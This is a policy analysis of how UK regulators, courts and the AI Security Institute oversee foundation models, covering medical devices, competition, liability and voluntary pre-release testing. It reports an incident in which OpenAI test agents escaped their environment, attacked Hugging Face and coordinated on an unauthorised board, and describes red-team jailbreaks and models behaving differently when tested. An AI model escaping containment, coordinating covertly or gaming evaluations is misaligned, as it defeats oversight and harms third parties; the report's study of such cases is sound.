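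A company that claims a medical purpose for its product has substantial duties. If a British firm builds a diagnostic tool on a foundation model, the firm is the manufacturer and is responsible for the whole device, including the part it did not train. It must show that the device is safe and performs as claimed and, for higher-risk classes, have an independent body assess it. Since June 2025 it has also had to monitor the device more actively after sale and report most serious incidents within 15 days. The foundation model's developer has none of these duties to the MHRA unless it sells a medical product itself, in which case a foreign developer also needs a UK representative to deal with the regulator.

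### The AI Airlock and the national commission

The MHRA opened the AI Airlock in 2024 to find out where these rules fit AI badly. In this regulatory sandbox, manufacturers work through difficult questions of evidence with the regulator and the health service. Taking part does not give a product approval. The MHRA chose five products for the pilot, including:

- a Philips tool that used generative AI to help write radiology reports;
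- an Automedica system that let clinicians put questions to a language model about official treatment guidelines;
- a Newton's Tree service for monitoring AI products after a hospital had installed them.

These trials dealt mainly with how to prove that a product is safe. A radiology summary has many acceptable wordings, so a developer cannot score it against one right answer, and clinicians have to judge which errors could harm a patient. Automedica's system retrieved passages from the guidelines before answering, to reduce invented answers, but someone still had to check that each answer matched its source. The monitoring trial addressed the risk that a product can become less accurate when patients or hospital equipment change. The pilot therefore supported checking AI products throughout their use, rather than only once before sale. A second round began in 2025 and included software that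 takes notes during consultations.

The Airlock included too few products to show how common these problems are. Its participants had also accepted that they were making medical products, so it revealed little about general chatbots whose developers deny any medical purpose.

The MHRA set up the National Commission on the Regulation of AI in Healthcare in September 2025 to advise on a new framework. Alastair Denniston, an eye specialist and professor, chairs it, and its members include clinicians, technology companies and patient representatives. It asked for evidence on whether the current rules were adequate, how to keep patients safe as products change after approval, and how to divide responsibility between manufacturers, hospitals and clinicians. The last question matters most for foundation models, because the answer could give the model's developer some of the responsibility or none.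 The commission's recommendations were due in 2026.

Ministers can make many changes to medical device law through secondary legislation under the Medicines and Medical Devices Act 2021, so they would not necessarily need an AI bill. But the MHRA's plan to move more AI products into higher risk classes would not affect a chatbot that is not a medical device.

### The foundation model reviews

The CMA was the first of the three regulators to study the developers themselves. Its first review, published in September 2023, covered the markets for training foundation models, supplying them to other businesses, and selling products built on them. The CMA found that competition could bring lower prices and better products, but that a few firms might gain lasting control over the necessary data, computing power and expertise. It proposed principles for keeping the market open, including access to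 these inputs, a choice of models, fair dealing and clear information about a model's risks and limits.

The CMA had become more worried by the time of its second review, in April 2024. It had identified more than 90 partnerships and investments involving the same firms: Google, Apple, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and the chip designer Nvidia. It described three risks to competition. Firms that control chips, data or cloud computing could restrict rivals' access to them. Firms that already dominate phones, search or office software could steer customers towards their own AI. Partnerships between large firms and developers could strengthen both positions.

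The principles were not binding, and the CMA's merger powers were poorly suited to partnerships. The CMA examined Microsoft's relationship with OpenAI for more than a year before deciding in March 2025 that it could not investigate further, because Microsoft had influence over OpenAI but had not gained control. It also concluded that it lacked jurisdiction over Amazon's and Google's investments in Anthropic. These decisions concerned the legal definition of a merger, so they do not show that the partnerships were good for competition.

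### What the 2024 Act lets the CMA impose

The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 lets the CMA act without waiting for a merger or proving that a company has broken the law. Since January 2025 the CMA has been able to designate a company as having "strategic market status" in a particular digital activity. The company must have substantial and entrenched market power and a position of strategic significance in that activity, and its turnover must exceed £25 billion worldwide or £1 billion in the UK. A designation normally lasts five years.

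The CMA can then set conduct requirements, which are rules written for that company. These may require it to offer fair terms, let customers switch, stop favouring its own products, or explain how its service works. If the rules are not enough, the CMA can investigate and order larger changes, such as making the company's systems work with those of its rivals.

When the CMA designated Google in general search in October 2025, it included the AI summaries that Google puts above its search results but left out the Gemini assistant for the time being. In January 2026 it proposed letting publishers keep their material out of the summaries without disappearing from ordinary search. Copyright law had not given British publishers a practical way to do that. The CMA could propose it because publishers depend on Google for readers, which gives Google power over the terms.

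The same Act would be harder to use against a newer developer, because a company can train one of the world's most capable models without having entrenched market power, especially if customers can easily move to a rival. The CMA has also considered the cloud market, and Verdict reported that in March it was weighing whether to designate Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. Designation could make it cheaper for a bank to change cloud suppliers, which would also help with one of the Bank of England's concerns.

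### Market power and safety

A company's market share says little about whether its model is dangerous, since a small firm can release a model that helps people write malicious software and a monopolist can be careful. The CMA examines whether customers have a choice and rivals have a fair chance. A safety regulator would want to know what the model can do, how people might misuse it, and whether its developer can control it.

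Competition and safety can conflict. More competition may push developers to release models sooner and spend less time testing them. Open-weight models help competition by giving small companies an alternative to the largest suppliers, but no one can recall a released model if it proves dangerous. If several developers agreed to delay their most capable models, the CMA might have to consider whether the agreement unlawfully restricted competition, even if they made it for safety reasons. The Competition Act 1998 allows some agreements whose benefits outweigh the harm, but the companies would have to show that customers received a fair share of those benefits.

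Competition can also make customers safer. A bank or hospital with several suitable suppliers can reject one that refuses to explain its tests. When customers are spread across suppliers, an outage at one also affects fewer of them. But customers can press only for the kinds of safety they care about. A bank has good reason to demand accurate mortgage advice but much less reason to pay for tests of whether the same model could help someone make a weapon.

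### Which regulators can reach a developer

Of the financial, medical and competition regulators, the CMA can act most directly on model developers. It can investigate a developer under competition or consumer law if there is a sufficient connection with Britain, and can set rules for a developer it has designated under the 2024 Act. The Information Commission can also act directly on developers through their use of personal data, and Ofcom through the online services they run. None of these regulators can use these powers to decide whether a model is safe enough to release.

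The MHRA can regulate a model developer directly only if the developer supplies a product with a medical purpose. Otherwise the regulator deals with the company that built the medical product, and that company has to get information about the model from its supplier.

The FCA, the PRA and the Bank of England mostly influence model developers through the banks and insurers that buy their models. They could supervise a developer directly if it became a financial firm or if the Treasury designated it as a critical third party. The Treasury has not yet designated a specialist model developer, so the regulators' ability to question OpenAI or Anthropic still depends largely on the terms a bank can secure in its contract.

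## What existing law leaves uncovered

Critics of the sector-led approach argue that each regulator can act on the uses of a foundation model in its own field, but none can act on the model those uses share.

### One fault and three users

Suppose a developer in California updates its model, and the new version occasionally drops the word "not" when it summarises a long document. A hospital in England summarises patients' records with a tool that a British software firm built on the model. A bank uses the same model to summarise mortgage applications, and a recruitment agency uses it for applicants' letters. A doctor then reads that a patient should have penicillin, when the record says she should not. The bank sees missed payments where there were none, and the agency rejects an applicant because the summary wrongly says she needs a visa.

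The hospital and the bank each have a regulator that can act quickly. If the software firm sells its tool for a medical purpose, the tool is a medical device and the MHRA can order it off the market. The Care Quality Commission, which regulates health providers in England, can also place urgent conditions on the hospital. The FCA can require the bank to stop using the summaries in lending decisions, immediately if necessary.

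Recruitment has no comparable regulator. The Equality and Human Rights Commission could investigate the agency, because errors about visas mostly affect applicants from abroad and may amount to indirect discrimination. But it would need evidence of a pattern, and equality law would probably not help if the same fault had garbled statements about driving licences instead.

Only the ICO could act against all three organisations. The UK GDPR requires them to keep personal data accurate, and the summaries contain false statements about identifiable people. The ICO could order each organisation to stop processing data in this way if it found out. The software firm must report a serious incident to the MHRA and the bank would probably tell the FCA, but the agency might tell nobody. No law requires the regulators to compare these reports, and the MHRA does not belong to the Digital Regulation Cooperation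 Forum. Each regulator could therefore mistake a fault in the model for carelessness by one organisation.

### Who could order the developer to repair the model

None of these orders would repair the model. The MHRA's order would bind the software firm, and the FCA's would bind the bank. The ICO can give a developer orders about the developer's own use of personal data. But when a bank sends mortgage applications to a model, the bank is normally the controller, and the developer only processes the data on its behalf. The duty of accuracy falls on the controller, so the developer would have good grounds to challenge an order to repair the model. The CMA can enforce the rights of consumers who subscribe to a chatbot, but hospitals, banks and agencies are not consumers.

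The developer would probably correct this fault within days, because its customers would complain and the repair would cost little. The missing power matters more when the developer disputes the fault, when a repair would make the model slower or less capable, or when no single customer can see the fault, as with a bias that appears only across thousands of applications. If the model is open-weight, the developer can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it.

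The critics are therefore right about the model but only partly right about its uses. Regulators can stop all three uses, though the recruitment agency is much less likely to attract their attention than the bank is.

### The Ada Lovelace Institute's studies

*Regulating AI in the UK* (2023), the Ada Lovelace Institute's study of the Conservative white paper, identified the weakness in recruitment. It examined whether the proposals covered the whole economy, whether regulators had the powers and resources to carry them out, and whether the government was moving quickly enough on foundation models. It found that large parts of the economy had either no regulator or several with uneven coverage, including recruitment and employment, education, policing, and central government's own work, such as administering benefits.

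For the same project, the law firm AWO worked through hypothetical cases in which AI harmed people. It found that data protection and equality law often failed to prevent the harm or give them a workable remedy. People might not know that an organisation had used AI, regulators lacked information or resources, and court cases were expensive. Because the cases were hypothetical, they can reveal defects in the law but not how many people those defects affect.

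Parliament has since loosened the restrictions on automated decisions, one of the protections that AWO examined. Silkie Carlo, director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, told a parliamentary committee in November 2025 that the change had "decimated" people's protections, Computer Weekly reported. That is too strong, because some safeguards remain, including a right to object after the decision. But this right is less useful to a job applicant who hears nothing than to a bank customer who receives a letter of refusal.

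In 2024, the Commons science committee, which shared the institute's concern about resources, supported working through existing regulators. But its chair, Greg Clark, wanted the next government to legislate quickly if any regulator turned out to lack the necessary powers, according to Computer Weekly.

### The human rights committee's diagnosis

Michael Birtwistle, the institute's associate director for law and policy, testified before the Joint Committee on Human Rights in October 2025. The committee held ten evidence sessions and received more than 70 written submissions before publishing its report on 14 September 2026. It divided the problems into those that arise before, during and after an AI system's deployment.

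Regulators cannot test AI systems before deployment or prevent their release, according to *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' press release accompanying the report. This is accurate for the foundation models underneath medical devices but too sweeping for the devices themselves, since an independent body must assess the higher-risk ones before sale. In the example, the law might require someone to check the hospital's tool, but nobody had to check the developer's update before three organisations began to rely on it.

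The committee found that, during deployment, even people who know an organisation is using AI struggle to establish what caused the harm. The patient's false summary passed through a developer, a software firm, a hospital and a doctor, any of whom might have introduced the error. The committee also doubted that human oversight was a sufficient safeguard. A doctor could catch the missing word by reading the full record, but hospitals buy the tool to save doctors from reading it.

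The committee's concerns about AI systems after deployment were uncertain liability, the speed at which harm can multiply, and the limits of what regulators can do. On the speed of harm, the report used OpenAI's July incident as an example of AI systems overriding instructions, according to Mondaq's *What Should AI Regulation Look Like*.

Most of this evidence was testimony from experts and campaigners, so it is more useful for explaining how harm happens than for measuring it. One regulator, the ICO, disagreed, telling the committee that AI's challenges to privacy were complex but not "insurmountable under the current legislation", according to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*. The ICO has the experience to judge this, but its answer concerns only personal data and not problems outside its field, such as a flaw that lets an agent escape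 from a test.

### The ten gaps in "Guardrails for growth"

The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee concentrated on the developers. On 13 October 2026 it questioned former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic who had left over safety concerns, then representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind. The AI Security Institute and senior officials appeared last. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, said the officials admitted that the government had not decided how or when to act (quoted in the committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026).

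The companies told MPs that they would not release unsafe models. But according to SCL, a society for technology lawyers, they had set different safety thresholds, and each judged whether its own systems met them. Outside evaluators had no guaranteed access to the models to check those judgements.

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026, listed ten gaps in British safeguards. The committee did not classify them. The table sorts them into gaps of remit and gaps of power. A gap is one of power if a public body already does related work but cannot compel a developer to cooperate.

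| What the committee found missing | Kind of gap | Closest existing safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions of unacceptable harm and risk thresholds | Remit | Each regulator sets limits within its own field |
| A legal right of access to models | Power | The AI Security Institute tests models by agreement |
| Independent verification of safety claims | Power | The ICO can audit the use of personal data |
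| Controls on training, internal use and containment | Remit | Data protection law covers any personal data involved |
| Safety evidence before release | Remit | Makers of medical devices must provide it |
| Mandatory incident reporting | Power | Separate duties cover data breaches, medical devices and essential services |
| Power to halt development or deployment | Power | Regulators can stop particular uses |
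| Safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse | Remit | None specific to open-weight models |
| Liability and redress | Mainly power, but of the courts | Negligence, contract, equality and data protection claims |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Remit | Employment law protects some disclosures |

Some of these classifications are debatable, because a new duty usually needs both a regulator and a power to enforce it. None of the ten gaps is mainly a shortage of money or expertise, although that is the most common complaint about the sector regulators. Larger budgets would help the ICO or the Equality and Human Rights Commission find the recruitment agency in the example, but would not give either body the right to inspect a model before release. Expertise would still matter under a new law, and the committee warned that the government could not manage AI safety without recruiting the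 right people.

The committee also wrote that most of the leading developers have their headquarters in the United States and China, "outwith the UK's jurisdictional reach". That overstates the difficulty, because British data protection law can apply to an American company with no office in Britain, as the Clearview AI case showed. But the phrase fairly describes a test or training run inside a foreign company, whose premises a British inspector has no right to enter.

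The committee agreed the report only four weeks after the October hearing, though it also drew on evidence from an earlier inquiry into AI and work. The report's list of gaps is most reliable on what the law does not require, which anyone can check against the statute book. It is harder to establish how much danger each gap creates, particularly for models that do not yet exist.

### Negligence and contract

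Even where no regulator can act, an injured person may be able to sue. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group that clarifies how English law applies to new technology, published a statement on liability for AI harms on 7 July 2026 (Freshfields, *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms*, 2026). The taskforce concluded that English law could resolve most disputes without special legislation, according to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?*. It also found that developers of general-purpose models would not usually be liable for unforeseeable harm further down the supply chain. The statement does not bind judges, but the High Court adopted the taskforce's earlier analysis of cryptocurrency as property.

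Contracts decide most of these questions between businesses. SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* noted that developers, toolmakers and business customers usually allocate the risk through warranties, indemnities and limits on liability. A large bank may be able to negotiate those terms, but a small recruitment agency will probably have to accept the developer's standard ones. English courts can strike down an unreasonable exclusion of liability, but the contract may place disputes under foreign law.

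The patient, the mortgage applicant and the jobseeker have no contract with the developer, so they would normally have to sue it in negligence and show that it owed them a duty of care, fell below a reasonable standard, and caused a foreseeable loss. The patient has the strongest claim if she is physically injured, though suing the hospital would still be simpler. The other two suffered only economic loss, which negligence law generally compensates only if the defendant took on some responsibility towards the claimant. They would do better to complain about the bank or the agency, and the mortgage applicant can use the Financial Ombudsman Service for free.

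Foreseeability is hard to apply to a general-purpose model. The developer may not have known about this hospital's tool, but it could easily foresee that customers would use a summarising function on important documents. If it had also seen the missing word in its own tests, its defence would be much weaker. The claimant would need those test records, and A&O Shearman expected in *AI liability* that evidence and causation would be central to AI disputes. Although English law can supply an answer, as the taskforce concluded, the claimant may therefore be unable to afford the case needed to get it.

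### Faulty software as a product

Under the product liability rules in the Consumer Protection Act 1987, a claimant does not have to prove carelessness. The producer of a defective product must pay for personal injury and some damage to property even if it took every reasonable precaution. The Act defines a product as "any goods or electricity", which fits a faulty kettle much better than an AI model running on a remote server. The Law Commission, the independent body that recommends changes to the law of England and Wales, described the Act as "no longer fit for purpose", partly because of AI, in its *Product Liability Terms of Reference* (December 2025).

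On 8 October 2026 the Law Commission published a 62-question consultation, open until 14 January 2027. Lewis Silkin's *Law Commission Proposes Major Reform Of Product Liability Law* (2026) explains that the definition of a product would include software and AI systems, however a company supplied them. The software's developer could count as its producer. The commission also asks whether AI models should be products in their own right, according to Marks & Clerk's *Law Commission Consulting On Changes To Product Liability Law* (2026). That question matters because the present Act already covers components. If a model counted as a component of the hospital's tool, the injured patient could sue the foundation model's developer as well as the British software firm.

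The proposals would also help with proof. According to Mondaq's *Will Great Britain Follow The EU With Reform Of Product Liability Law?* (2026), a defendant in a case of exceptional difficulty would have to either accept that the product was defective, with damages starting at 50% and open to adjustment, or try to disprove a presumption of defect. This would reduce the advantage a developer gets from being the only party that can examine the model. But the commission would keep the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, which would be useful to developers of models that even specialists do not fully understand.

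A foreign developer may also be hard to sue. The commission therefore proposes extending liability to others, including UK representatives and certain online marketplaces, where no British producer or importer can be found, according to Legal 500's *AI, Apps, And Algorithms* (2026). The proposals would not help the mortgage applicant or the jobseeker, because they extend compensation to psychiatric illness and destroyed data but not to a lost loan or job. The commission expects to report in late 2027, and the government would then decide whether to legislate. In the meantime, Northern Ireland has to follow the EU's new product liability directive, which covers software, but Great Britain does not have to.

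### Employees who see a danger first

Employees may know about a dangerous model long before a customer or regulator does. SCL reported that the former employees who spoke to the business committee described commercial pressure, restrictive contracts and financial disincentives to raising concerns. They chose to leave, so their evidence may not represent the typical employee, but it matches the committee's finding that the companies judge their own safety.

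British law protects workers from dismissal or other ill-treatment if they disclose certain kinds of wrongdoing in the public interest, including crimes, breaches of a legal obligation, and dangers to health or safety. Workers can report to their employer or, under further conditions, to an official body on a government list. A confidentiality agreement cannot remove this right.

An AI company may not breach any legal obligation by releasing an inadequately tested model. A worker who reports the release has to rely on the danger to health or safety, which may be easy to show for a model that helps make a weapon but harder for one that evades monitoring. No body on the list deals specifically with the safety of foundation models. The worker could tell the ICO about personal data or the Health and Safety Executive about a workplace hazard, but neither could do much with a warning about an agent's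 behaviour in tests. Many of the relevant employees also work in California, where British employment law will rarely protect them.

### If the victim had been British

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cyber security test broke out of the test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI worked out only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its technical report, published in August.

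METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the agents' behaviour and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

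In Global Security Mag's *Pacing AI innovation?*, Eric Capuano of the security firm Black Hills Information Security attributed the break-in to an agent with too much access and nobody watching the logs, and denied that it was "a swarm taking over the internet". METR's findings make the coordination hard to dismiss, but they are compatible with his explanation of how the agents got out. That explanation also matches the British government's view that ordinary precautions would almost certainly have prevented the incident.

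If Hugging Face had been a British company, it would probably have had to report the attack. A company must tell the ICO within 72 hours about a breach of personal data that puts people at risk. The NIS Regulations set a similar deadline for larger cloud services to report serious disruption, and a company that hosts other people's models might count as one.

OpenAI would have had no equivalent duty to tell a British regulator that its agents had attacked someone. If the agents had taken personal data from a British company, the ICO could have investigated and demanded information from OpenAI, though OpenAI might have disputed its jurisdiction. Capuano wanted reporting to be mandatory when an agent causes a security incident, with enough technical detail for others to defend themselves. A reporting duty alone would not have warned the victim in July, because OpenAI did not identify its agents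 until a week after the attack ended. OpenAI would also have needed to monitor its agents properly.

An inspection would have been harder to arrange. The ICO can audit how a company uses personal data, and the police can search premises in Britain under a warrant if they suspect a crime. But the main hacking offence requires a person to have intended unauthorised access, and OpenAI's staff apparently did not. The AI Security Institute could have asked to examine the test but could not have required OpenAI to agree. None of these bodies could have entered a data centre in the United States to inspect it.

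No British regulator could have halted the test or the model's training. The ICO could have ordered OpenAI to stop using stolen personal data, and the victim could have asked a court for an injunction against further intrusion. OpenAI contained the agents itself once it identified them, and Axios reported in August that it had paused some training for two weeks. Those were sensible steps, but OpenAI decided when to take them and when to resume.

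### How much the government's reply answers

Narayan replied for the government in February that regulators should oversee the vast majority of AI systems at the point of use. The hospital and bank examples support this position, because their regulators can stop a dangerous use without knowing how the developer trained the model.

For *Under the radar?* (2024), the Ada Lovelace Institute reviewed the evidence on evaluations of foundation models and interviewed 16 experts. It found that testing a model alone cannot establish that a product built on it is safe. A model could pass every reasonable test while its developer had no idea how a busy hospital would use the model's summaries, so checks on developers cannot replace regulation of hospitals.

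Deployers also make choices. Ludlam and colleagues argue that businesses must remain responsible for how they use AI, and cite Goldman Sachs, where people have been accountable for automated trading for 20 years. The comparison works for a bank that builds and tests its own trading system, but less well for a recruitment agency that rents a model it cannot inspect and learns about an update after it has rejected the applicants.

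The government has not publicly answered the human rights committee's findings. Its response was due by 14 November, and Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* reported that the deadline passed with no commitments. Ministers may still have an answer, particularly as they were preparing Burnham's statement on AI at the end of that month.

Existing law leaves two main gaps in dealing with ordinary faults in general-purpose models. No regulator can make a developer repair such a model, and none is responsible for noticing when a hospital, a bank and a recruitment agency report the same fault. The first gap may seldom matter while customers can press for repairs. The second could leave patients exposed for weeks to a fault that another industry has already found. Neither gap is a reason to remove the hospital from the MHRA's oversight or the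 bank from the FCA's.

The reply is weakest on what happens before anyone uses a model. It leaves open the gaps in access, verification, containment, reporting and the power to halt, because these concern how developers train, test and release models. A developer that publishes an open-weight model makes its most important decision before any sector regulator is involved. The agents that entered Hugging Face were still in testing and had no customer, so regulation at the point of use did not apply to them.

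## The AI Security Institute and testing by consent

The AI Security Institute (AISI) examines frontier models, often before release, which is one part of what a regulator of those models would do. It is a research body inside government, and no Act of Parliament set it up or gave it powers. It can test an unreleased model only if the developer agrees.

### From safety to security

The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) traces the institute to a 2023 meeting in Downing Street between Rishi Sunak and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sunak recalled that the pace of AI development had surprised even them. That year his government put £100 million into a taskforce on foundation models led by the technology investor Ian Hogarth, and in November, at the Bletchley Park summit, it turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute.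 Hogarth, an early backer of Anthropic, sold his stake after he joined.

Peter Kyle announced the institute's present name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025, three days after Britain declined to sign the Paris declaration. In a letter to the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that the institute would focus on risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. He created a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office, and told the institute to test models from any country, open or closed. He also ruled out work on bias and freedom of speech.

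The institute's work changed less than its name. It had studied weapons and cyber attacks from the start, and Kyle kept its research into whether models could become dangerous without anyone misusing them. But its original remit had also covered harm to society, including bias. A foundation model trained on prejudiced hiring records, like the one that cost Ms Smith her job, is now outside the remit of the public body best equipped to examine it.

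AISI is well funded for a body of its kind. The New York Times put its total government backing at £360 million and its staff at roughly 100, drawn from the intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies. The Greek news site Reporter.gr gives an annual budget of about £66 million, which fits the Associated Press' estimate that the American equivalent receives about one-eighth as much. AISI's annual budget is more than six times the combined £10 million that the Conservatives gave all the sector regulators in 2024. But AISI pays most of its staff no more than £145,000 a year, and many of them turned down far larger offers from AI companies.

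### How a test works

The leading companies agreed in principle at Bletchley Park to let governments test their models, but the AI Security Institute (AISI) still has to settle with each one which version it will receive, when, and with which safeguards switched on. The British government signed general memoranda with Anthropic in February 2025 and OpenAI in July 2025, neither of them legally binding. AISI has a separate research memorandum with Google DeepMind.

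The government will not say which models these arrangements cover. An MP asked in January 2026 whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given AISI their latest models before release, as Google DeepMind had done with Gemini 3. According to Parallel Parliament, Narayan answered that the government did not give "a running commentary" on testing because of commercial and security sensitivities. Outsiders therefore mostly learn about access when AISI publishes a result or a developer mentions the test.

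Once AISI has a model, it measures what the model can do without its usual safeguards, which often requires a version that ordinary customers cannot get. Its testers also try to get past the safeguards on the version that the public will use. In a session observed by The New York Times, four testers tried to make a chatbot explain how to produce a biological weapon. The chatbot refused until an automated program had sent it thousands of prompts, then gave a detailed answer. In another exercise, the team took about six hours to get past the safeguards against hacking advice on OpenAI's newest chatbot.

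AISI then gives its findings to the developer, which tries to repair the weakness and reports back. AISI can continue testing after release, and it needs no permission to test an open-weight model. But it does not receive information about how the leading models are trained, so it has to infer a model's dangers from its behaviour. Some of its researchers study whether models recognise a test and behave differently during it, which would make a reassuring result less reliable.

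The public sees only some of the results. Kyle said in *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference* that the government could not discuss the results publicly but would share them with allies. AISI also passes findings to the British security agencies and aims to publish where it can. There is a good reason for the secrecy, because a full account of how to break a model's safeguards would help criminals do it. But the secrecy also makes it hard for Parliament to supervise AISI. Byrne (2026) complained in *Business and Trade Committee meeting* that his committee had asked to meet the institute in July and received no firm reply for almost two months. AISI gave evidence to the committee in October.

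If AISI thinks a model is too dangerous to release and the developer disagrees, the developer decides. AISI cannot delay the release or order a fix. It can argue with the developer, warn ministers and the National Cyber Security Centre so that they can prepare, or publish its view and risk losing access to the company's next model. Because its exchanges with developers are private, outsiders cannot tell how often a developer has overruled it.

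### Three evaluations of 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced its Mythos model but did not release it to the public, fearing that the model could find and exploit weaknesses in networks around the world. According to The New York Times, AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive Mythos for safety testing, and it published findings within six days. That spring AISI also reported that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could complete a 32-step simulated attack on a company's network much faster than the 20 hours a skilled human would need. According to Westminster Brief, a minister told the Lords in June that AISI had used its early access to Mythos and a second Anthropic model, Fable, to identify risks in advance.

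In another study, the AI Security Institute (AISI) found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as the best closed models, which developers keep on their own servers, released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. If AISI finds that a new closed model can break into a certain kind of network, British organisations may therefore have about half a year before criminals can run a similarly capable model on their own machines.

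On 1 December, the day after Burnham appeared before the Liaison Committee, AISI published results from a test called Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built the test with the American security firm SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre helped review the network's defences. Earlier tests of this kind often contained a deliberate weakness for the model to find, but this one did not. AISI told each model to take control of the research systems and gave it no other guidance.

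According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A typical run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) gives a time of just over five hours for GPT-6.2 Astra, presumably its fastest run. AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing the test, and a model solved it the first time AISI used it.

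AISI called these results "a floor, not a ceiling", because more money, better tools or human help could improve them. That is true of the models' abilities, but the test also made the attack easier. The network had automated protection but no human defenders, and one important security feature was off for technical reasons. A configuration error also let the models reach protected systems without first breaking in from outside. The simulated company was small and had no cloud services, unlike most real ones. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre said the results did not prove that AI could reliably defeat any well-defended organisation, but he called them a significant step up and told British organisations to review their risk assessments.

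These evaluations have mainly helped people prepare, by warning defenders of what was coming and giving ministers evidence that did not depend wholly on the companies' claims. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before release. CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* reports that AISI has evaluated more than 30 frontier models and publishes its testing software, Inspect, for others to use.

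How much safer the models have become is less clear. In every system it had tested by December 2025, AISI had found a "universal jailbreak", a technique that defeats a model's safeguards across many kinds of request. PauseAI UK (2026), a campaign group that wants to halt the development of more powerful models, quoted this finding to Parliament, along with AISI's observation that safeguards vary considerably between models. After two years of AISI's advice, developers may have made attacks slower and more expensive, but a determined team could still get past their safeguards.

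### The Seoul commitments and Gemini 2.5 Pro

The companies made their most detailed promises on 21 May 2024, when 16 of them, including Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul that Britain and South Korea co-hosted. They agreed to assess the severe risks of their models before and during deployment, and to set thresholds at which a risk would become intolerable. They promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. They also agreed to publish their safety frameworks before the next summit and to be open about how they applied them.

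The wording on outside testing gave the companies a lot of discretion. They would take account of evaluations by independent experts and by their "home governments", as appropriate, and would explain how outsiders were involved, "if at all". For Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, the home government is that of the United States. Nobody was responsible for deciding whether a company had kept its commitments.

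In March 2025 Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public as an "experimental" model, and it published the model's safety report some weeks later. PauseAI UK coordinated a letter in which more than 60 British politicians from several parties accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments. They wanted the company to say what it counted as deployment, publish safety reports on a fixed timetable, and name the outside bodies that tested each model. In August 2025 *Time* magazine confirmed that AISI had not received Gemini 2.5 Pro before its release. Google replied that it was honouring its commitments and that AISI had been among the model's testers, but it did not claim that AISI had tested the model before the launch.

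The politicians had a stronger case on transparency than on access. Google had promised to be transparent about its risk assessments, and a report published weeks after the public starts using a model does little to inform anyone's decision to use it. The "experimental" label is a weak excuse, because it made no difference to what a malicious user could do. But the commitments did not clearly oblige an American company to give a British institute access to its model before the public. They were vague enough for 16 rival companies to sign, which also made it almost impossible to prove that one of them had broken them.

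Google changed its approach with Gemini 3, giving AISI access before release. The letter and the press coverage may have contributed to this change. If so, public embarrassment can sometimes have the same effect as a legal duty, but only when the company cares about its reputation and someone finds out what it did. PauseAI UK concluded that voluntary sharing was not enough for AISI to get the information it needed.

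### The American request of September 2026

In August 2026 Narayan told Reuters that Britain's early access to frontier models was "really, really unique" and that he would consider regulation to force testing if circumstances changed, ITPro reported. Circumstances changed on 1 September, when Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute*, this was the first time the institute had missed a pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model.

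AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, confirmed the loss in a letter to Liam Byrne. He wrote that Anthropic had made clear at the launch that "no organisations outside of the US had access to the model". AISI had still tested GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release two days after Mythos 5.1. Anthropic said in its announcement that it was coordinating with the American government to widen access as quickly as possible (quoted in Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*).

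On 24 September, CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers* cited a Politico report that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers until the American government had reviewed them. The Office of the National Cyber Director made the request, with the stated aim of securing American systems before partners received the models. An unnamed official told Politico that this was the policy for every new frontier model, "because they're American companies". A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

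Later reports often used stronger words. Infosecurity Magazine wrote that the Trump administration had blocked access by all testing bodies outside the United States, and LBC's *AI breach of UK cyber defences 'likely, if not inevitable', minister warns* called it a ban. The first accounts described a request to two companies, and neither the White House nor the companies published its terms at the time. In practice, the request may not have differed much from a ban. Earlier in the year the administration had stopped Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national, so the company knew that refusing could have consequences.

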